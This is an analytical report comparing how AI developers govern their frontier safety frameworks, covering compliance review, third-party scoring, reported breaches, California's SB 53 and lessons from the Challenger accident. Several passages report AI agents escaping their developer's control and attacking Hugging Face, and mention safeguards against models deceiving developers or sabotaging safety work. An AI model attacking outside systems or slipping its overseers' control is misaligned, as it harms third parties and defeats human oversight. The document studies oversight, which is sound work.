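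The Code also requires signatories to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to provide assurance to the board or another independent body that the company's risk processes are adequate. That person should have the support of an internal audit function and of external assurance "as appropriate". Microsoft's reference to internal audit and board oversight fits this well. xAI has signed the same commitment, but its framework mentions neither an auditor nor its board.

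Regulators may become the most important outside checkers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies. If those are not enough to establish whether a company has complied with the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It would be checking compliance with the law rather than with the company's framework, but the two overlap a good deal for a company that relies on the Code to show compliance, because the Code requires it to implement its framework.

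### The comparison companies and their embedded evaluators

Anthropic made the clearest commitment to external compliance review of the seven. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it was to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Because the review covers procedure, the reviewer would check whether Anthropic ran its evaluations on time and sent the results to the right people. Anthropic said it expected to revise the exact scope, since nobody had done such a review for this kind of policy before.

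Most of Anthropic's published outside reviews have been of a different kind. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR published both versions of its review and explained how they differed. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and promised to publish another review if the revisions materially affected its opinions.

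Reviewing a company's argument tests its reasoning, which neither a model test nor a procedural audit would do. Anthropic could follow every step of its policy and still reach a badly supported conclusion, and only a reviewer who read the argument would object. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

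In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Employee-level access makes real compliance review possible. An outsider who tests a model through an interface sees what the model does that day, while someone with an employee's access may be able to see when staff ran a test, on which version, and what they wrote to one another about the result. But METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, which puts them in a weaker position than bank examiners, who have legal powers and cannot be sent away by a bank that dislikes their findings.

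OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using several assessors makes it harder for OpenAI to depend on one sympathetic reviewer. However, each works within an agreed scope, which determines whether it checks compliance. A specialist in the inner workings of models, for example, may never check whether OpenAI held a required meeting.

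OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises less than this. OpenAI will have third parties evaluate a model's capabilities, or try to break its safeguards, if it decides that the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Insiders check compliance with the framework. The Safety Advisory Group oversees it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can require information from management. Neither company has made embedded evaluators a condition of releasing a model, so either could end its arrangement and still release models.

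Google DeepMind took part in METR's early 2026 assessment but is not covered by these two arrangements. Its framework leaves the involvement of outsiders to the company's own judgement. Its provision for internal review is better, because adherence is assessed before each yearly update, while Microsoft's internal audit has no regular date. But Google DeepMind does not say who carries out the assessment or whether it will publish the result.

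### Grades

The grades below are for compliance review, so outside tests of models do not raise them. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of its policy, and Google DeepMind's is for version 3.0 of its framework.

| Company | Compliance review | Who reviews | Outsiders' part in compliance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | General | Nobody identified | None promised |
| Meta | Assigned | Internal governance function | None promised |
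| Microsoft | Independent | Internal audit | None promised |
| Amazon | General | Nobody identified | None promised |
| Anthropic | Independent | A third party | Review about once a year, and METR staff with employee-like access |
| OpenAI | Assigned | Safety Advisory Group | Possible, depending on the scope of embedded assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Assigned | Unspecified governance bodies | None promised |

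Microsoft gets the same grade as Anthropic because the scale measures whether the reviewer is outside the chain that builds the model. Microsoft's grade rests on a single phrase, and outsiders can't tell whether the audit has ever taken place. Publishing the date and scope of each audit would fix that without revealing anything sensitive.

Meta is close to the independent grade. It would need to say that its governance function checks compliance with the framework and reports the findings to the board, and the function may already do both. OpenAI is also close, since its board committee could review adherence in place of the group that management appoints. Amazon already has a programme that a reviewer could work in, and only needs to appoint one. xAI could return to the assigned grade by restoring its December audits and saying who conducts them. Giving that work to someone other than the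 risk owners would be better still.

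## What outside assessors found when they scored the frameworks

None of the four companies promises to let outsiders check whether it follows its safety framework, but anyone can read and judge the published text. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute have done so and given the frameworks scores. Both groups scored Anthropic and OpenAI well above these four companies, but they differed on Google DeepMind. Some of the scores are for versions that xAI, Meta and Microsoft have since replaced.

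### Sixty-five criteria from older industries

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of a company's total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

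A company could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. A mark of 10 means the framework barely mentions the matter, 50 that it describes a partial approach with important gaps, and 100 that it meets the highest possible standard. The researchers marked companies down for wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 marks, so companies and readers can dispute any of them.

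The researchers read only the frameworks, leaving out model reports, research papers and separate company policies.

| Company | Text assessed | Total | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 2025 edition | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | 25% |
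| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | | 18% | 20% |

Meta had the highest total of the four companies but the lowest governance score. It earned its total by describing in unusual detail how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and by stating which outcomes it wanted to prevent. Microsoft scored only 7 per cent for identifying risks but had the third-best governance score of the seven companies assessed.

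The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since few AI companies have had long to build risk management like that of banks and nuclear operators. The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. It would get 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median score was 20 per cent. That gap was the largest among the four groups of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for measuring the risk of an advanced model may not exist yet, which would make a missing audit function harder to excuse than a vague threshold.

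The 75 per cent calls for caution because some of the best marks belong to companies that do not build the most capable models, and such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make. G42, an Emirati company, received 90 per cent for promising yearly external audits of its compliance, and its governance score of 38 per cent was second only to Anthropic's. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. This need not have biased the marks, but a framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria.

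### Recomputing Microsoft's governance score

The governance score is a weighted sum of six parts, each of which is the average score on two to six criteria.

| Part of governance | Weight | Microsoft's mark | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 37.5 | 9.4 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Audit | 20% | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| Oversight by the board or another body | 20% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
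| Culture | 10% | 31.7 | 3.2 |
| Transparency | 5% | 58.3 | 2.9 |
| Governance score | 100% | | 25.0 |

The mark for decision-making is the average of four criteria. Microsoft received 75 each for its risk owners and its procedure for release decisions, but 0 for a management risk committee and for escalation procedures after an incident. Its audit mark is the average of 50 for internal audit, the highest of the twelve companies, and 10 for external audit.

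A single judgement can also noticeably change a company's governance score. Microsoft's 75 for risk owners was the highest mark any company received on that criterion. Stelling and colleagues gave it because Microsoft delegates authority over risk to senior executives, although it does not say which posts they hold. A stricter reader could reasonably have given 25, which would have cut Microsoft's whole governance score from 25 to 22 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that assessors could disagree over the boundary between a partial and a moderate answer.

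### How much the weights matter

The researchers based the weights on their own estimate of what matters most. They published every mark, so anyone can recalculate the scores with other weights. The third column below weights all six parts equally, and the last leaves out culture and transparency and keeps the proportions among the other four.

| Company | Published governance score | Equal weights | Without culture and transparency |
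|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 53% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 29% | 22% |
| Amazon | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 14% | 11% |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon keep the same ranks throughout. The order of the other three is much less stable, and xAI drops from fifth to last when culture and transparency are excluded from the scoring.

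Culture accounted for more than a third of xAI's governance score, despite having a weight of only 10 per cent. xAI received 50 for its leadership's tone, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", and 50 for risk culture, partly for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. A company can make such statements without assigning anyone a task. Its 75 for staff reporting was better justified, because the August 2025 text protected employees who reported breaches.

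Some important provisions hardly affect the score. Staff reporting is one of three criteria under culture, so it makes up about 3 per cent of the governance score and less than 1 per cent of the total. Having an executive risk officer carries the same weight. None of the 65 criteria covers who must approve changes to the framework, so a company that let one executive rewrite its thresholds would lose no points directly. Anthropic did get a little credit under board oversight because its board approves changes.

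The external audit criterion has a different problem, because it covers outside reviews of risks and safeguards as well as reviews of whether the company followed its framework. Amazon's outside testers only test models, but it scored 50, the same as OpenAI, while Microsoft, Meta and xAI each scored 10.

The study is better at catching small changes of wording. When xAI replaced its February 2025 draft, the researchers scored it again and lowered several marks. In the draft, xAI had committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might give such specialists unredacted versions of what it published. Google DeepMind also lost marks when it replaced the names of three internal councils with a general reference to a governance function. However, the summary of Google DeepMind's strengths still praises it for having those councils, which suggests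 the researchers lost track of which version they were describing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a much wider range of conduct. Its six domains run from tests of dangerous capabilities to the harm that products have already done, and two of them relate to governance provisions. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used evidence available up to 8 November 2025. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covered nine and used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

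Neither edition covers Microsoft or Amazon. The institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their released models are on a public leaderboard, with some allowance for region. SaferAI's study is therefore the only one of these assessments that gives numerical scores to Microsoft's and Amazon's governance provisions.

The institute gathers the evidence, and a panel of academics and policy specialists grades it from A+ to F. The panel had eight reviewers in December and seven in July. Each reviewer grades the domains that match their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with A as 4.0 and F as 0, and averages them to score each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't test the weights as they can with SaferAI's study.

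Risk governance is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain. The institute got both the indicators and the underlying evidence from SaferAI. The panel did all the grading itself, but the two assessments are not fully independent, so agreement between them is somewhat weaker confirmation than it looks.

The governance and accountability domain is narrower than its name suggests. One of its four indicators covers the company's legal structure and its ability to put safety before profit, and the other three cover whistleblowing. A company could score well in it without a responsible officer, a process for approving changes or a compliance review.

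| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+, then B- | B-, then B |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ both times | C+, then C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+, then C | C- both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+, then C- | D, then D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+, then D | D, then F |

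### Why Meta and xAI changed places

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The ranks make Meta's improvement look larger than it was. In December, xAI, the Chinese company Z.ai and Meta scored within 0.07 points of one another. By July, Z.ai had dropped to 0.88, so Meta would have ranked fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10.

In December, Meta already scored slightly higher than xAI on safety frameworks (1.62 to 1.50) and on governance and accountability (1.28 to 1.20). xAI's overall score was higher because of the information-sharing domain, where it scored 2.20 and Meta scored 0.85. Reviewers marked Meta down in that domain because its leaders dismissed extreme risks and the company lobbied against regulation.

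The reviewers gave Meta better grades in July because of the threat modelling in its new framework (its account of how a model could lead to a disaster), its increased internal and external testing, and a shift in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a change of leadership. In December they had found it unclear who at Meta had the authority to make decisions. By July Meta had given that authority to two officers, and the reviewers objected instead that the board had no power over deployment. They also criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds and for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

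xAI lost ground in almost every domain. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They described its framework as lacking a defined decision-maker and any advisory, audit or oversight body, so that its thresholds were "effectively non-binding". Its grade for current harms, already an F in December, stayed there after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of real people, including minors.

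Some of the change in grades probably reflects which companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. xAI answered it for the December edition but not for the July one, and Meta did the reverse. The answers matter most for whistleblowing, because companies publish little about it. In December the institute could credit xAI for the internal whistleblowing policy the company had described. In July it had no such description, and xAI's governance grade fell to an F. Declining to answer is a fair reason for a lower grade on openness, but it does not show that xAI had abolished its policy.

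Answering the questionnaire is also one of ten indicators in the domain on sharing information. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, backed by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still have a strong safety framework. These two indicators probably have little effect on the overall score, since the domain is one-sixth of the total, but xAI's and Meta's scores were close enough in December that a small effect could have changed their order.

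### METR's comparison

In its December 2025 survey of the same twelve frameworks, METR recorded which of nine elements each framework contained but gave no scores. It printed the relevant passages beside the matching parts of the EU Code and SB 53.

Accountability policies, update policies and safeguards for released models are the only elements that appear in all twelve frameworks. Capability thresholds appear in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and serious efforts to find everything a model can do in seven. Governance therefore seems to be the part of a framework that companies find easiest to agree on, but SaferAI's scores suggest the opposite.

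The two results are compatible because METR counted even bare statements of intent. The same difference explains their results on stopping work on a dangerous model. METR's survey lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development and deployment, while Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10 per cent for its policy on pausing because they were judging how firm the commitment was. METR's comparison is evidence that a large developer with no text on accountability would have been an exception by the end of 2025. It cannot show which of the twelve would hold up under pressure, and METR did not design it to.

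### Where the assessors agree

Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second in both sets of scores, clearly ahead of all four companies. On SaferAI's governance criteria, OpenAI scored 35 per cent, ten points above Microsoft and more than double the scores of Meta and xAI. In both editions of the Index, OpenAI's grade for safety frameworks was higher than Meta's and xAI's. The lead holds under every weighting in the table above, and two groups of judges found it using different methods, though they shared some evidence.

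Google DeepMind fits this pattern less well. Its governance score of 12 per cent in SaferAI's study is lower than that of any of the four companies, yet the panel has consistently placed its framework above Meta's and xAI's. Most of the difference arises because the panel grades the whole framework, and Google DeepMind's has strong sections on risk categories and on how securely to guard its models. On governance, the reviewers made much the same complaints as SaferAI, criticising the lack of clear decision-making authority and of any audit mechanism. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer.

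The same effect is stronger for staff reporting. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 0 because its framework does not mention a reporting channel, but the December edition of the Index rated the company's whistleblowing policy the best of any company, based on its questionnaire answers. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25 per cent, although OpenAI has published a detailed policy separately. Reading only the framework is a reasonable rule because a framework is a public commitment, unlike a private questionnaire answer, but the rule penalises companies that keep their policies in several documents. SaferAI also left out a second document that Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, because its researchers considered the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive.

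The three leading companies therefore differ on governance. Anthropic and OpenAI have written stronger provisions than xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind is ahead because of its treatment of risks and its policies outside the framework, but its governance text is weaker than that of Microsoft, which the Index does not cover.

Neither SaferAI nor the institute could verify much of what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with good internal practices will score badly if its framework is terse, and that a company with good promises will score well even if it follows through poorly. They also scored whether a process exists on paper, not whether it would work, so a company could earn a high mark for hiring an outside auditor with no relevant expertise. The panel also looked at conduct, including lawsuits and reported retaliation, but it too had to assume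 that official company reports were truthful.

### Scores that the 2026 texts have overtaken

Of the four companies, only Amazon still has the framework that SaferAI's researchers assessed, so its scores of 18 per cent overall and 21 per cent on governance remain fair. The scores below for the other three companies no longer match their current frameworks.

| Company | Mark in SaferAI's study | What the company changed in 2026 |
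|---|---|---|
| xAI | 75 for staff reporting | Removed the provision |
| xAI | 50 for defining the harm it aims to prevent | Removed its definition of catastrophic risk |
| Meta | 0 for staff reporting | Described a planned reporting protocol |
| Meta | 0 for an executive risk officer | Made two officers responsible for the framework |
| Meta | 0 for internal audit | Described an internal governance function that reviews risk management |
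| Meta | 50 for its policy on pausing | Allowed work to continue once safeguards reduce the risk |
| Microsoft | 90 for describing its governance, partly for six-monthly reviews | Moved to reviews at least every twelve months |
| Microsoft | 75 for how often it tests models | Stopped repeating in-depth tests every six months |

Meta's governance score has probably risen most. If a new assessor gave Meta the marks that Microsoft received for internal audit and staff reporting, and the mark that Anthropic received for its Responsible Scaling Officer, Meta's governance score would rise from 15 to about 25 per cent, level with Microsoft's old score. Those marks would be generous, since Meta's protocol was unfinished and its Director of Alignment and Risk can be overruled, but the estimate leaves out any credit for the new references to the board. Meta's marks for identifying risks might also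 rise, because it now covers loss of control, but its mark for pausing would probably fall.

xAI has moved the other way. Removing staff reporting alone would take its governance score from 16 to about 13 per cent. The small size of that drop says more about the weights than about the provision, which was the only part of xAI's text that gave an ordinary employee a way to object.

Anthropic's scores are also out of date because it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July panel graded the new version and raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B-, although one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from pausing unilaterally had weakened frameworks across the industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has not changed since SaferAI read it.

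The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, so the December figures are best read as a record of 2025. The July edition of the Index is more current for Meta, because the panel had seen its April framework, but it is out of date for xAI. The panel gave xAI a D for its December 2025 framework. On 30 June, four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, xAI replaced that framework with one that had weaker governance provisions.

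## What a missing provision does and does not show

Most criticism of thin safety frameworks relies on an argument in four steps.

1. A published framework records what a company has bound itself to do.
2. A company can skip or drop anything it has not bound itself to do, and outsiders will not notice.
3. Responsible officers, change approval, noncompliance reporting and compliance review make drift harder.
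4. Companies with thinner provisions are therefore more exposed to drift.

Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that safety practice at xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon is exposed to drift, not that it has loosened. That would still be worth knowing, because outsiders tend to learn about drift only after something has gone wrong.

### Rules in other documents

Large companies rarely keep all their rules in one place. Elsewhere, Microsoft and Amazon have both described AI governance arrangements that are missing from their frameworks.

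| Provision | What Microsoft's transparency report adds | What Amazon's OECD report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | A council led by two executives, with quarterly oversight meetings | A central governance team |
| Change approval | No approver in its account of the council | No approver, only general reasons for updating policies |
| Noncompliance reporting | A whistleblower policy revised to deal with AI concerns | No channel for staff |
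| Compliance review | Regular contact with a board committee | Teams that assess model builders against internal requirements |

Microsoft's framework leaves its AI governance programme to unspecified Executive Officers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that senior leaders oversee the programme through quarterly meetings with a Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. If Microsoft put this in its framework, its grade for running the framework would probably rise from general to assigned, because an engineer who noticed a missed screening would know which body to approach. The grade would not reach independent, because Scott is also executive vice president of AI.

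The revised whistleblower policy partly addresses the concern that Microsoft's existing channels are unsuited to complaints about AI testing. But Microsoft does not explain what it changed, or whether the people who handle reports can now call on technical experts.

Microsoft also says in the report that the February 2026 changes to its framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". This is hard to reconcile with the change log, since the new text dropped the promise to repeat in-depth tests at least every six months. Microsoft may still be running those tests on the old schedule, in which case it does more than the framework now requires. Or it may have stopped before February, in which case it was violating the earlier edition. The statement may also be imprecise. In any case, a company's framework and its practice can change independently.

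Amazon's case is weaker. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that coordinates policy reviews, updates and compliance. Other teams write requirements for the staff who build AI systems and assess their progress. This partly identifies who runs the programme that contains Amazon's safety framework, so a "general" grade for running it looks a little harsh. But Amazon answers many of the questions on dangerous capabilities and security by referring readers back to the framework, and it identifies no approver for changes and no channel for staff, so its two "absent" grades stand.

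Rules in these documents are also less binding than rules in a framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists a large developer's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that can lead to a penalty under SB 53. Nothing equivalent covers a transparency report, which Microsoft could rewrite next year without justifying the change. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong as a claim about what companies do, but fairly sound as a claim about what they can be held to.

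### Breaches on record

Outsiders can fairly easily notice when a company drops a commitment from its published framework. Anyone can compare two editions, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies on a public dashboard. It is much harder to tell when a company has skipped a step, particularly one it never promised to take.

xAI has the clearest reported breach among the four companies. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported in autumn 2025 that xAI had violated the safety policy it published that August by releasing a model called Grok Code Fast 1, according to company documents. SB 53 was not yet in force. Such a breach would be harder to show now that xAI has removed its numerical conditions for release.

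The three-day delay described earlier was one of four shortfalls that Anthropic itself disclosed in October 2024. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating its policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. It had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, out of some evaluations. And it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The omitted techniques seem the most serious because they can make a dangerous model look safe, while a late test only delays the result.

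In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report released with the model.

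OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour just as the rule was about to constrain it. Someone not involved in the launch should make that kind of decision, and Anthropic's policy used to assign it to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The question came up again in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard for models it used internally at large scale.

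The Midas Project argues in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that such cases fit a pattern, in which commitments seem to give way whenever they conflict with releasing a model. This is a campaign group's interpretation, and a group that looks for violations will collect few examples of companies keeping their commitments.

The record of departures from safety frameworks is also skewed towards companies that promise more. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed governance provisions of the seven and the best-documented departures, partly because outsiders had precise commitments to check. There seem to be no comparable public allegations against Microsoft or Amazon. They may have followed their frameworks perfectly, but Amazon has never had a reporting procedure to breach. Counting breaches would therefore be a bad way to rank these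 companies.

### Enforcement

The law now requires some practices even if a company's framework does not mention them. SB 53 requires a yearly framework review and an anonymous reporting channel for certain staff. Companies must also give those staff a notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it, according to Morrison Foerster. National Law Review adds that whistleblowers who win their cases can recover their legal fees. But companies still decide whether to have responsible officers, change approval and compliance review.

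Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that, under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be. That decision could matter most to xAI, since a strict reading might not accept its two sentences on governance.

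As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised any of the seven companies over its governance under SB 53 or the EU AI Act. In the EU this is unsurprising, because the European Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August.

California has come closest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August into the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), which also mentions broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with state law. He announced a lawsuit on 16 November.

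The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most relevant to governance, it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control.

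No court has ruled on these allegations. The state sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the heading of the complaint does not cite SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state may still invoke SB 53.

The investigation has also shown how hard it is to check a company from outside. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to find out what happened, a reader of a framework has little chance of doing so.

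The lawsuit also gives companies an awkward incentive to promise less. Part of California's case is that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, and a company that had given fewer assurances would be less exposed to that claim. SB 53 has a similar effect. Public nuisance law does not depend on what a company has promised, so silence is not a complete defence. But a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a short, vague framework is legally safest.

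In August, about three months before the lawsuit, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering its competitors.

### Do procedures prevent drift?

The idea of drift owes much to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) studies the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The immediate cause was the failure of a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules. She had expected to confirm the usual explanation at the time, that they had broken the rules under pressure to launch.

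After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found for the first time that hot gas had damaged an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and recorded the risk as acceptable in the formal reviews before each flight. When later flights came back with more damage, the earlier decisions made it look familiar. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". No single decision was reckless, and people with the right authority had approved each one.

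On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12°C), and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. The engineers had been asked to prove that the launch was unsafe, although the usual practice was to require proof that it was safe.

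NASA's experience suggests that governance provisions may not prevent drift. NASA had officers, approvals and reviews, and drift happened anyway. Repeated sign-off even contributed to it by turning a worrying anomaly into a documented, accepted risk. NASA's internal safety staff did little to stop it, partly because they got their information from the engineers they were supposed to check.

After foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators found that NASA had grown used to a problem it had seen on earlier flights, as it had before the Challenger accident. They recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's requirements and all waivers of them. This is close to independent change approval, and it suggests that whether a provision is independent or only assigned matters more than how long the text is.

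Research on audits supports the same conclusion. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

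AI companies still choose their own outside evaluators. These evaluators may well be more conscientious than the auditors in Gujarat, and METR has criticised companies that gave it access. But the experiment there suggests that who selects and pays a reviewer deserves as much attention as whether a review happens.

Audits can also look at the wrong thing. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of whom could not get out. Weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate for meeting an international standard on working conditions.

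The evidence on internal reporting is more encouraging. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that American companies whose staff made more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may attract more reports. Having a reporting channel also doesn't guarantee that it works. Wells Fargo had an ethics line while its staff were opening large numbers of accounts without customers' permission, and some employees said the bank dismissed them after they used it.

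Provisions make drift harder only if the people involved can get their own information and can object without serious consequences for themselves. Meta's two officers therefore offer only limited protection, since one manages the other. Meta is still better placed than xAI or Amazon, where it is unclear who would be expected to object.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Detailed governance provisions do not necessarily protect a company's commitments. Anthropic had the most detailed provisions of the seven companies, but it dropped its best-known promise on 24 February 2026. Its board had to approve changes, an officer oversaw compliance, and staff had a way to report breaches.

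Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic now commits to a smaller set of safeguards, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It lists more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

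The main reason Anthropic gave, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is a collective action problem: if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation, and to security measures that no company could achieve alone.

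According to GovAI, Anthropic saw a further problem with its old policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. This serious argument applies to any framework that relies on a company to report bad news about its own product.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's safety promises. GovAI's researchers were more sympathetic, but thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They added that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

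Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because, as GovAI notes, a footnote had always let the company loosen its safeguards in some circumstances. In the first version this in effect meant an extreme emergency, but the second also covered cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI considers it better to admit such limits than to keep a promise the company would not follow. That seems right, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for letting people believe for more than two years that the promise was firmer.

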